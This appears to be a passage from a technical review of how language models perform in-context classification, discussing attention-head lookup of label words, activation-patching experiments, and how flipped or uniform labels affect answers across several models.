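The subspace might also hold information the model uses to reach the verdict, rather than the verdict itself. In Qwen3-8B, the activations within it separated valid from invalid arguments, but in Gemma-4-12B they clustered by the argument's form, such as whether the second premise affirms or denies something. Similarly, Geiger and colleagues' subspace for word entailment turned out to hold the two words and not the relation between them.

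A stricter test would fit the subspace on arguments with the labels 1/2 and remove it from the activations for the same arguments with the labels A/B, or with 1 and 2 exchanged. If accuracy fell to chance each time, the model would need the same directions whatever the labels were. An experimenter could then copy only the activation's components along those directions, and only at the last token, from a 1/2 run into an A/B run. A high flip rate would be better evidence for a transferable answer than a high flip rate from swapping the whole vector, because one or two numbers can't hold much of a summary of the sentences.

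## How does the model find the label word that the prompt uses?

In the lookup account, a model verbalizes its answer by searching the prompt for demonstrations whose class matches the query's and copying the label beside them. Gao and Gao traced the steps of this search in most detail in Qwen3-4B.

### Attention as a lookup

An attention head searches the prompt with three kinds of vector, which it computes from the residual stream. At the position it is updating, it computes an attention query $t$. At every position it can read from, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $u_j$. The score of position $j$, its share of the attention and the head's output are

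$$s_j = \frac{t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j u_j$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The key determines how much attention a position gets, and the value determines what the head copies from it. The formula for $\alpha_j$ is a softmax, so the shares always add up to 1, and the head has to attend somewhere even when no key matches. Many heads then attend to the first position in the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink.

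Gao and Gao mostly used prompts with four, six or twelve demonstrations in this layout:

```
The otter slept on the riverbank -> foo
The soup needed more salt -> bar
The bread cooled on the table -> bar
A hawk circled over the field -> foo
The cheese melted over the potatoes ->
```

The right answer is "bar". Suppose a head at the final arrow has keys, values and attention queries that are single numbers. At a label token, the key is +1 if the sentence before it is about an animal and −1 if it is about food. The value is +1 for "foo" and −1 for "bar". The query is about food, so the attention query is −1, and the four label tokens score −1, 1, 1 and −1. The first position scores 0 and has a value of 0, and we ignore all other tokens. The exponentials of the scores add up to 7.17, so each food demonstration gets 2.72/7.17, or 38%, of the attention, and each animal demonstration gets 5%. The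 two animal demonstrations contribute 0.10 to the output and the two food demonstrations contribute −0.76. The total is −0.66, which favours "bar".

The next table shows what happens when we change one thing at a time.

| Change | Attention to demonstrations 1 and 4 | To 2 | To 3 | To the first position | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 38% | 38% | 14% | −0.66 |
| Labels exchanged | 10% | 38% | 38% | 14% | +0.66 |
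| Third sentence about an animal | 15% | 56% | 8% | 21% | −0.49 |
| Query about an animal | 76% | 5% | 5% | 14% | +0.66 |
| First position scores 3 | 3% | 10% | 10% | 76% | −0.18 |

Exchanging the labels changes the values but not the attention. Changing the third sentence changes its key, which moves the attention but leaves the values the same. If a real model works like this, copying only the values between prompts should reproduce the effect of exchanging the labels, and copying only the keys should reproduce the effect of changing the third sentence.

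### What the label tokens hold

Gao and Gao exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout their prompts and left the sentences unchanged. In Qwen3-4B, the margin for the originally correct label moved by −7.18 nats. A complete exchange should reverse the margin, so it must have been about 3.6 nats to begin with. (The experiment on the query's class used prompts with an average margin of only about 0.7, so the sizes of effects from different experiments are not comparable.)

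They then copied the keys and values at the label tokens from the exchanged prompt into the original one. Copying both at every layer reproduced the −7.18 exactly, but this would happen even in a model with random weights, so it is not evidence about the mechanism. The prompts differ only at the label tokens, so every other position starts from the same input. After the copying, those positions also receive the same information in each layer, so their activations must match those in the exchanged prompt. Gao and Gao point this out and treat the result as a check on their code.

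On 72 prompts, copying only the values in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B reproduced 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. The model's attention heads share their values in groups, with eight groups per layer. Three of the 72 groups in these layers accounted for about half of the effect.

In the second experiment, mentioned earlier, replacing the sentence in one of six demonstrations with one from the other class moved the margin by −2.87 nats. Copying the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for −2.35 of this, or 82%. The paper's text attributes this figure to keys, but its results table lists it under keys and values together. A cleaner comparison uses only the eight heads whose attention favours the matching labels most sharply.

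| Change to the prompt | Whole effect | Copying these heads' keys | Copying their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence from the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The label's identity acts through the values and the sentence's class acts through the keys, but the separation is not perfect. Exchanging the labels also changed the keys enough to move the margin 0.56 nats in the wrong direction, so these keys must contain some information about the label word as well as the class.

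### How the class gets into the label token

At first, a label token contains information only about its own word. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from the label token back to its sentence and add the class to the label token's residual stream. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, but the top twenty together account for 64 to 92%. Removing six of them does no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers, so the model evidently doesn't rely on any small set of them.

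The model can only attach a label to a class that it represents. Gao and Gao tried to teach it distinctions such as whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, or what its third letter is. The model never learned them, however many demonstrations the prompt contained, and a linear probe could not decode these properties from the last position in any layer. When Gao and Gao added a class direction to the label tokens and the query by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%, so the later heads could evidently use the class once it was there.

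This supports the earlier suspicion that a model given "cat" and "dog" as labels for entailment mostly learns new names for a distinction it already makes. But the evidence is a correlation over a few tasks in small models. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the largest Codex model did learn a hidden numerical threshold from its prompt, and it probably did not already represent that threshold.

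The order of the prompt also limits what information a key can contain. The first label token can't attend to anything after it, so the model computes its key before the later demonstrations show what the task is. "The otter slept on the riverbank -> foo" could begin a task that separates animals from food, statements from questions, or English from Spanish. For the first demonstration to be useful in all three tasks, its label token has to hold several properties of the sentence, and the model must select the relevant one later. Gao and Gao found a separate class direction for each task, which is compatible with this. The selection could happen at later label tokens or at the query.

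### The class of the query

Two heads in layers 22 and 23 carry 40% of the effect of changing the query's class, while random pairs of heads from the same layers carry less than 4%. The direction these two heads write is almost perpendicular to the direction that represents the class at the label tokens, with a cosine of only 0.07 between them.

They can still match, because a head transforms the two positions differently before it compares them. If $h$ is the activation at the last position and $h_j$ the one at label token $j$, the score is (leaving out normalisation and the encoding of position)

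$$s_j = \frac{(W_Q h) \cdot (W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

with separate learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. One direction can stand for "food" in the query and another for "food" in a demonstration, provided that the matrices bring them together. To check this, Gao and Gao worked out which directions at the last position would raise the scores of matching labels in layers 24 to 29. These directions span a subspace that contains 64% of what the two heads write, against 4% for a random subspace of the same size.

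The model therefore has no single "class vector" shared across positions. A probe that reads the class at the label tokens may fail at the last position, even if the model successfully matches the two positions.

### From a match to a word

About ninety heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the query with the demonstrations and copy labels. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, whereas removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02 nats. No single head in the model directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so at least seven heads must contribute to a margin of 1.3 nats.

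When the researchers removed seventeen of the twenty readers, the margin fell by 0.89 nats with one pair of arbitrary labels. Amplifying the other three fourfold recovered only about half of this loss, and amplifying them eightfold made things worse. The seventeen must therefore have supplied something that the other three lack, not just more output strength.

Gao and Gao traced what happens after the copying by changing the class of one sentence and moving only the twenty readers' outputs at the last position into the original run. This reproduced 60% of the change in the margin. About a quarter of the readers' effect passed through attention heads in the last six layers, about 40% passed through the feed-forward parts in those layers, and the rest went directly to the scores of the label words.

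The order of the demonstrations also affects copying. The readers attend more to recent labels, and the most recent label in the prompt above is "foo", which is wrong. Another 24 heads, in layers 22 to 34, counteract this by lowering the score of the last label. Without them, the average margin rises by 1.39 nats, but the model becomes biased toward whichever label came last.

The model copies reliably only when labels repeat. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Heads in layers 1 to 9 detect that a label token has occurred before, which contributes to a signal at the last position that some label has repeated. This signal lowers the score of the first position, so the readers' attention shifts from there to the labels. In three readers, adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels lowered the first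 position's score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels. For comparison, the first and last rows of the toy table differ by 3 in this score.

The signal indicates that a label has repeated, apparently regardless of which label it is. If so, remapping the labels consistently should leave the signal unchanged. However, the known detectors account for only about half of the signal, and Gao and Gao could not find the source of the other half.

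Copying a label and choosing the right one can develop separately. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models both already copied repeated labels at the earliest training checkpoint tested. The larger model learned to match labels by class only later, and the smaller one never did. A model can therefore answer with a word from the prompt's label space without relating that word to the query.

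The softmax also predicts how much attention the matching labels should receive as their number changes. Suppose that $n$ of $N$ labels match, that each matching label scores $L$ more than each non-matching one, and that $R$ stands for everything else, including the first position. The share of attention on the matching labels is then

$$m = \frac{n e^L}{n e^L + (N - n) + R}$$

In the toy example, $n = 2$, $N = 4$, $L = 2$ and $R = e$, so the formula gives 76%. Gao and Gao fitted $L$ and $R$ for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B, and it predicted the share fairly well on prompts with one demonstration per class.

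It failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the median error was 0.15 and most heads gave the matching labels less attention than predicted. One head put 18% of its attention on the matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Each head seems to give the matching labels a nearly fixed amount of attention, so additional demonstrations spread it over more labels. Gao and Gao have no explanation for this. A simple lookup therefore describes well how the model chooses a label in short prompts, but the scores must change as the prompt gets longer.

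### Earlier accounts

*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed that information from the demonstrations collects at the label words in early layers and moves from there to the last position in later layers. The experiments mainly used GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on four classification datasets with the default labels.

To test the first part, they stopped label words from attending to any earlier words in either the first five layers or the last five. This changed the output considerably in the first five layers but made little difference in the last five, as did blocking random other words. In one example, the model still gave the correct label "World" a higher probability than the other labels after the blocking, but its five most probable words now included a line break, "The" and "Google", and no labels. The blocking may have damaged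 the model's ability to predict that a label comes next more than its ability to distinguish the classes.

In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with the stored activations of the label words and of formatting such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J's accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. It was 40.8% with the same label words and formatting as plain text, so the activations hold a good deal of information about the demonstrations. But the activations of randomly chosen other words, again with the formatting, reached 52.3% in the best of twenty draws. The model therefore also stores usable information outside the label words.

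They also found early evidence about keys: on a dataset with six types of question, GPT2-XL was most likely to confuse types whose label words had similar keys. But with default labels, the keys could be similar because of the words as well as the classes. They repeated the blocking and attention tests in LLaMA-33B on film reviews with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", and found the same pattern. So the two stages do not depend on meaningful labels, although these tests do not separate keys from values.

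In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) proposed that, with "foo" and "bar" as labels, attention values carry the label, while queries and keys measure how similar the last position is to each demonstration. When the prediction changed from "foo" to "bar", the important heads moved their attention from one set of labels to the other. Intervening on 1% of the heads lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must often have given the wrong label or some other word. Gao and Gao's sentence exchange adds evidence of what the keys hold, because it changes the class next to a label but not the label.

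*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning in three steps. The model first encodes each text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". It then merges this encoding into the label token. Finally, it searches for label tokens with an encoding similar to the query's and copies from them. Replacing a demonstration's label with a wrong one hardly affected which attention heads did the merging, so the model seems to merge the text's encoding into whatever word follows it.

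The steps were tested in Llama 3 8B by cutting the attention between particular tokens. With four demonstrations, the model scored an average of 68.6% across six datasets.

| What they cut, in all layers | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| From the query's text to the last position | −28.4 |
| From the token before each demonstration's label to that label | −3.4 |
| From the demonstrations' labels to the last position | −10.2 |
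| No cut, but no demonstrations either | −17.9 |

Cutting the third connection did less harm than removing the demonstrations, which suggests that the model can answer without looking up labels. These runs must have used meaningful labels, since the model scored 50.7% without any demonstrations and guessing would have given 32.5%. With such labels, the model can go directly from its encoding of the query to a familiar word, which Cho and colleagues call direct decoding. It can't do this with "cat" and "dog", so we expect the same cut to do much more harm with those labels.

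Cho and colleagues' second cut blocked only one path to the label token. The loss was small because the label could still attend to the words of its own sentence, as the heads that Gao and Gao describe do.

Cho and colleagues' best evidence for two stages comes from Llama 3 70B. They classified queries by comparing the activation at the last position with the average activation of each class, which they computed from 256 labelled examples. At layer 34 of 80, this method was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the model's own output. (Layer 34 is also where the "cat"/"dog" swaps began to work in Llama-3.1-70B.) They conclude that early layers classify the text and later ones verbalize the result. The comparison favours the classifier, which had 256 examples while the model had four, but it still shows that much of the class information is available well before the output.

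### How well the findings replicate

Gao and Gao repeated parts of their analysis in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They count a step as replicated if the effect has the same sign, its confidence interval excludes zero, and the control shows no effect, even if the size of the effect differs.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging the labels (nats) | −7.18 | −5.55 | −4.92 |
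| Changing one sentence's class (nats) | −2.87 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| Heads that write the query's class | two carry 40% | more heads | spread over layers 10–27 |
| Share of a class change that twenty readers carry | about 60% | all | about half |

In SmolLM3-3B, keys and values in layers 21 to 29 together reproduced 53% of the label exchange. Gao and Gao state that the values carry the exchange in Llama-3.2-3B too, but the figure they give comes from copying keys and values at every layer, which would succeed in any transformer. The sentence exchange is better evidence of a common mechanism. Its effect in Llama-3.2-3B is small but comes from label tokens in the middle layers (7 to 20), as the account predicts.

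Repetition also matters less in Llama-3.2-3B, which still produced a label in 67% of prompts without any repeated label, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. The readers in Llama-3.2-3B also seem to affect the output without relying on later layers.

These findings come from short sentences, two classes and at most about a dozen demonstrations. Gao and Gao found similar components in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but they did not test larger ones or entailment. Their classes are properties of a single sentence or a string of invented words. To use entailment as a key, the model would first have to compute a relation between two sentences for every demonstration.

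### Inference and verbalization when the name is in the prompt

The lookup account keeps the separation between an answer and its name, but changes what verbalization needs. Let $c$ be the function that finds the class of an input, and let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the input and label word of demonstration $i$. The model then computes

$$\text{output} = v\big(c(q), \{(c(x_1), y_1), \dots, (c(x_n), y_n)\}\big)$$

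Remapping the labels changes only the $y_i$. In the original formula, $v$ took as input a list that assigned a word to each class. Here the model doesn't need to construct that list, because the assignment remains spread across the demonstrations and $v$ extracts it from them each time it outputs an answer.

This fits the earlier suggestion that naming errors are more common on hard datasets such as ANLI, because a model that misjudges a demonstration would store its label under the wrong class. When the labels are "true" and "false", the model could avoid some naming errors by decoding the answer directly. But nobody seems to have counted how often models store labels under the wrong class.

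This account may also explain the results of the swaps by Tao and colleagues. Before the query's class reaches the last position, a swap there has no class to transfer. Once the class has arrived, but before the readers have copied a label, the activation can direct later heads to the "cat" demonstrations. After the copying, the activation already contains "true". These stages overlap in Qwen3-4B, as noted earlier, so a swap in that model might work in only a few layers, or never work very well.

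On this reading, a successful swap tests the demonstrations as well as the query. The class copied from a run with the labels "true" and "false" has to match keys that the model computed beside "cat" and "dog". Both the class and the keys would therefore need compatible formats across the two label spaces.

There is also some evidence that the model uses the same components for different labels, at least when the labels are arbitrary. In the corrected version of the sufficiency test described earlier, Gao and Gao kept the same 79 heads of Qwen3-4B active with two pairs of invented labels. The model retained 49% of its margin with one pair and 59% with the other, while random sets of heads retained almost none. With a larger set of 189 heads, the margin was higher than in the intact model for both pairs. That set evidently leaves out heads that normally suppress the answer, so it supports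 the task without reproducing the normal computation. The test also covers only the last position and does not show that each head has the same function with both pairs.

Copying keys and values separately between label spaces would be a closer test. An experimenter could take the label-token keys from a prompt that uses "foo" and "bar" and put them into the same prompt with "zorp" and "quil" as the labels. If the keys store the class in a common format, the model should still choose correctly between "zorp" and "quil". Copying the values instead should make it answer "foo" or "bar".

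## What happens when label words conflict with what the model expects?

Swapping a task's usual label words seems to interfere mainly with the choice of output word, while the model can still work out the query's class. The most detailed evidence comes from Gao and Gao, who wrote the same prompts with four pairs of labels and measured how strongly the demonstrations and the label meanings affected the answer.

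### The same prompts with four pairs of labels

The prompts covered four distinctions: animals or food, English or Spanish, questions or statements, and good or bad implied sentiment. Each version had 96 prompts, with twelve demonstrations per prompt. The next table shows the labels for the animal and food sentences, and Qwen3-4B's average margin over all four distinctions.

| Version | After animal sentences | After food sentences | Average margin (nats) |
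|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | foo | bar | 1.62 |
| Rare words | zorp | quil | 1.57 |
| Natural | animal | food | 5.40 |
| Flipped | food | animal | 0.35 |

The correct label is always the one that fits the demonstrations, so the correct answer to a flipped prompt about an otter is "food". In the flipped version, a margin of 0.35 nats makes "food" only 1.4 times as probable as "animal". In the natural version, a margin of 5.40 nats makes "animal" about 220 times as probable as "food".

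A margin near zero fits the results in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed eight flipped demonstrations on 51.6% of the items in one sentiment dataset and 52.6% in another. The paper also reports that its models overrode the meaning of the labels in exactly 0% of cases. But it counts an override only when a prediction matches both the original label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so the rate would be zero for any model.

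### Splitting the margin

Suppose the demonstrations add $R$ nats to the margin and the meanings of the words add $P$ nats in favour of the usual label. In a natural prompt, both favour the correct label. In a flipped prompt, they oppose each other. So

$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{flipped}} = R - P$$

and solving for the two parts gives

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}$$

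For Qwen3-4B, $R$ is (5.40 + 0.35)/2, or about 2.9 nats, and $P$ is (5.40 − 0.35)/2, or about 2.5 nats. Across the three models Gao and Gao studied, $R$ was between 2.7 and 2.9 nats and $P$ between 2.2 and 2.7. The flipped margin is small because the two influences almost cancel, although either alone would produce a confident answer.

We can calculate $R$ and $P$ from any two margins, even if the model doesn't add two separate influences. For example, word meaning might contribute 1.50 nats in both versions, while the demonstrations contribute 3.90 with natural labels and only 1.85 with flipped ones. The margins would again be 5.40 and 0.35, so the formula would again give a $P$ of about 2.5 instead of 1.50. A model that relies less on its demonstrations when their labels are flipped would therefore seem to rely more on word meaning than it does.

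The margin with symbols is another reason not to treat $R$ as fixed. "Foo" and "bar" have no meaning that favours either class, so the 1.62-nat margin must come almost entirely from the demonstrations. With "animal" and "food", the part attributed to the demonstrations is nearly twice as large. The demonstrations evidently have more influence when their labels are meaningful words, even after we subtract the direct effect of meaning.

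### Meaningful words recruit more heads

Gao and Gao repeated the sufficiency test described earlier with natural labels to find out where the additional influence comes from. The 79 heads they identified in Qwen3-4B using invented labels kept only about a quarter of $R$, and the corresponding sets in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B kept a little under half.

They then removed the remaining heads one at a time on prompts with natural labels. In Qwen3-4B, this added 73 heads in layers 16 to 27 and 37 in layers 28 to 35, where they had expected at most ten, bringing the total to 189. With all 189 heads, the model lost only 0.16 of its 2.87 nats of $R$, whereas a random set of the same size preserved almost none of $R$. The search added 52 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 15 in SmolLM3-3B.

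In Qwen3-4B, several of the additional heads with the largest effects put 40 to 70% of their attention on labels that match the answer. They attend in much the same way when the labels are symbols, but then they barely affect the margin. The search through the demonstrations therefore looks similar for both kinds of label, and the difference arises in how the heads' outputs affect later computation. Gao and Gao suggest that many weak heads can raise the score of a word like "animal", while only a few can do this for an arbitrary token. That would change verbalization but not the inference function.

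### Does word meaning bypass the lookup?

Gao and Gao conclude that the part of the margin that follows word meaning lies outside the circuit that copies labels. One of their reasons is that removing the feed-forward parts, except the late ones in the circuit, reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and by 1.1 with symbols. But the margin with natural labels was also much larger to begin with. If these figures come from Qwen3-4B, the reductions are 70% and 68% of the original margins, so the removed parts would be about equally important for natural labels and symbols.

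Removing the late heads outside the circuit gives clearer evidence. It raised $P$ by about 2 nats in all three models, so these heads normally reduce the influence of word meaning. $P$ therefore does not depend on them, but it could still depend on heads inside the circuit.

A result from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B suggests that at least some of the 189 heads are important for the effect of word meaning. $P$ did not fall when only these heads remained active at the last position, but it fell by 5.98 of its 6.75 nats when a random set of 189 remained instead. The heads may bring the class of the query to the last position, since the model needs some such information to prefer "animal" for a sentence about an otter. It is also possible that the search on natural-label prompts added heads that specifically carry word meaning, because both influences raise the margin on those prompts.

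Most plausibly, the model classifies the query once and then uses the class in two ways. It searches the demonstrations for a matching label, and it also goes directly from the class to its usual name, which Cho and colleagues call direct decoding. Both produce the same word when the labels are natural. Flipping the labels would leave the classification unchanged but make the two produce different words. However, the influence of the usual name might also come from a loose association, such as the one between "otter" and "animal", without any classification. Gao and Gao's experiments do not rule this out.

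### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Wei and colleagues found that large models follow flipped labels and small ones mostly don't. Gao and Gao measured the influence of both the given labels and the model's expectations in Qwen3 base models of four sizes.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural margin (nats) | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Flipped margin | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
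| Part that follows the demonstrations, $R$ | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows word meaning, $P$ | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| $P/R$ | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Heads that reduce $P$ | 23 | 24 | 54 | 74 |
| Their summed effect | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

As models grow, word meaning has more influence, but the influence of demonstrations grows faster. At 8 billion parameters, the flipped label is nearly three times as probable as the usual one. The smallest model already has heads that copy labels and heads that oppose word meaning, so following flipped labels need not depend on a component that appears only in large models.

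Gao and Gao attribute the rise in the flipped margin partly to the heads that reduce $P$, because the summed effect of those heads rises with the margin. Four model sizes are weak evidence for this, since most quantities that grow with the model would show the same pattern. The summed effect of the heads that support the correct answer also rises with each increase in model size. Some of the jump between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters may come from examining more heads, since the search covered 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the larger ones.

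Instruction tuning multiplied both influences by about 2.5 in Qwen3-4B. $R$ rose to 7.30 nats and $P$ to 6.75, which implies a margin of about 14 nats with the natural labels and 0.55 with the flipped ones. The ratio $P/R$ changed only from 0.88 to 0.92. The tuned model would be far more confident with the natural labels but still close to undecided, on average, with the flipped ones. It may still give confident answers in both directions with the flipped labels, because opposite margins cancel in the average. The 189 heads from the base model kept 79% of $R$ in the tuned model, so tuning seems to have strengthened much of the existing mechanism without replacing it.

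### Late heads that copy labels against their meaning

If the conflict is about which word to choose, we would expect flipped labels to have most of their effect late in the model. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested this in *Overthinking the Truth* on 14 classification datasets, using prompts that gave every class another class's label. They used the logit lens to read off an answer after each layer and scored it against the original labels.

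The scoring also corrects for a constant preference for one label. In a two-class task, an answer counts as correct if the probability of the correct label is above that label's median probability over the dataset. A model that always gave "positive" a high probability would therefore not score higher for doing so.

Accuracy was similar with correct and swapped labels in the early layers, but diverged in later ones. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. Halawi and colleagues then removed different parts of the model after layer 16.

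| What remained after layer 16 | Correct labels | Exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention heads only | 65.8% | 38.0% |
| Nothing | 64.0% | 47.7% |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads had almost the same effect as removing the late layers, while removing the feed-forward parts made little difference. The late heads are evidently responsible for much of the influence of the exchanged labels. This explanation doesn't apply equally to every model, since removing the late heads in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX slightly lowered accuracy with exchanged labels, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

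These results only partly support the idea that the model first finds the original answer and then overrides it. Even with everything after layer 16 removed, GPT-J scored 16 points lower with exchanged labels than with correct ones. The gap in the full model was 28 points, so more than half of it was already present by layer 16.

Halawi and colleagues also looked for heads that attend to the labels of demonstrations in the same class as the query. They scored each head by its attention to these labels minus its average attention to the labels of each other class. Removing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap by 38.9% on average and hardly affected accuracy with correct labels. They had selected the heads on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, so the effect extended to tasks not used to select them.

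They call these "false induction heads", but the heads appear to do the same job as the readers in Gao and Gao's account. The result is "false" because the labels in the prompt are wrong. The small loss with correct labels also makes sense, because the model can name the class directly when the labels have their usual meaning.

Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2. When the labels in the demonstrations were exchanged, the middle layers scored above chance with the original words but not with "A" and "B". They conclude that a model doesn't treat exchanged labels as a mere renaming. But "A" and "B" have no prior meaning, so if the demonstrations consistently put "B" after positive reviews, "B" is the right answer. Lower accuracy in the last layers then means that the model has learned the labels in the prompt. We would also expect chance accuracy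 in the middle layers if the model had classified the review but not yet retrieved "A" or "B", because the lens compares only those two labels.

### When all the demonstrations have one label

Unlike flipped demonstrations, uniform ones do not distinguish the classes. In Liu's experiment described earlier, all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat" and every query described a dog. The next table gives the accuracies, with Liu's ± values for the balanced prompts.

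| Model | All labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% ± 35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% ± 39 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% ± 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% ± 25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% ± 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% ± 7 |

The balanced prompts are a weak control for most of these models. Random guessing would give 50%, so Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3.5-0.8B did little or no better than chance. There is little evidence that these three could classify the queries correctly, so we can't infer that uniform labels changed answers that would otherwise have been correct. Qwen3-8B's result is more convincing, although a general bias towards answering "dog" could also have contributed to it.

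Liu describes ten test items per class for each task. The repeated runs for Pythia-1B's patching experiment used different orders of the same eight demonstrations, and the confidence intervals come from resampling those runs. The intervals therefore don't measure how much the result would change with other sentences. The large spreads in the table suggest the order alone has a large effect.

In a related test, a single "dog" demonstration placed last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration placed first had no effect. The model may have repeated the last label it saw, which would score 100% because every query described a dog.

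The right answer to a uniform prompt is also unclear. If all the demonstrations describe cats, "dog" is a reasonable answer to the query. If some describe dogs, the labels fit the rule "always answer cat" better than they fit any classification by species, so a model that answers "cat" may be following the most plausible rule in the prompt.

Liu labelled each demonstration with "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb", nonsense words that did not represent classes. Four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on these five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should find no coherent concept in such labels and return to meaningful answers. But a Bayesian learner could also infer that any word from the list may follow a description. A person who saw this prompt would probably not expect "dog" to come next either. The result shows that the demonstrations largely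 determine which words the model finds likely, but not whether the model identified the animal.

In the four-class experiment, when the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" a probability of 35% on dog descriptions, and Qwen3-8B gave it 41%. Pythia-1B gave it 3.5%. The Llama and Qwen results contradict Liu's description of the demonstrated labels as an exhaustive vocabulary. These two models could apparently recognise that the labels were kinds of animal and use the usual name for a new kind, which nonsense labels would not allow.

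In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) separately measured how much each attention head in Llama3-8B contributes to making the label words probable and to choosing the correct one among them. For the first, they calculated how much of the head's output lay in the space spanned by the output vectors of the label words. For the second, they calculated how strongly that part of the output favoured the correct label over the others.

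They compared both rankings with a ranking of induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed them. On average, the strongest 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% at promoting the label words as a group, but around the middle at selecting the correct one, as a random set of heads would. Heads like these could make a uniform prompt produce "cat" even if the model has correctly classified the query.

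### Was a correct answer overridden?

Liu makes a stronger claim, that the model computes "dog" in the middle layers and then replaces it. This claim rests partly on the logit-lens scores for Llama-3.2-1B described earlier, which fall from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 0%. The high scores may reflect only a constant preference for "dog", which Halawi and colleagues' scoring would have removed. With balanced labels, the score also falls in the upper layers, to 49%, so the preference for "dog" largely disappears even when the demonstrations include correctly labeled dogs.

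Liu's patching experiments try to establish the cause. The source prompt had balanced labels and the receiving prompt had uniform ones, with the same query in both. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs at the last token in layers 7, 10 and 11. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the source run. Liu measures this as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{uniform}}}{P_{\text{balanced}} - P_{\text{uniform}}}$$

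and reports an average of 98.4%.

The high recovery means that these attention outputs carry almost everything that distinguishes the two prompts. But the copied outputs may have supplied the word "dog" itself, which is a label in the source prompt and not in the receiving prompt, so the result doesn't show that the patch uncovered an answer the model had suppressed. The patch also only restored the behaviour of the balanced run, in which Pythia-1B was right on 56% of the items.

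In Llama-3.2-1B, copying five of the sixteen layers recovered 89%. Copying all sixteen necessarily recovered 100%, for much the same reason as when Gao and Gao copied the keys and values at every layer.

Liu also removed the two heads in Pythia-1B that most directly favoured "cat" over "dog". The probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy with balanced labels fell. Liu suggests that other heads compensated. Alternatively, removing support for "cat" may not add support for "dog". In GPT-J, removing a few copying heads did make the original labels more likely, but those prompts contained all the labels and the model could still learn from them how to answer.

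### When the demonstrations disagree about the task

Late changes can also occur when the answer itself is still unsettled. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) asked models to infer an arithmetic operation from examples, with one example changed to follow a different operation. For instance, one example might use multiplication while the rest use addition. The examples conflict over the rule, but no label word has changed its meaning.

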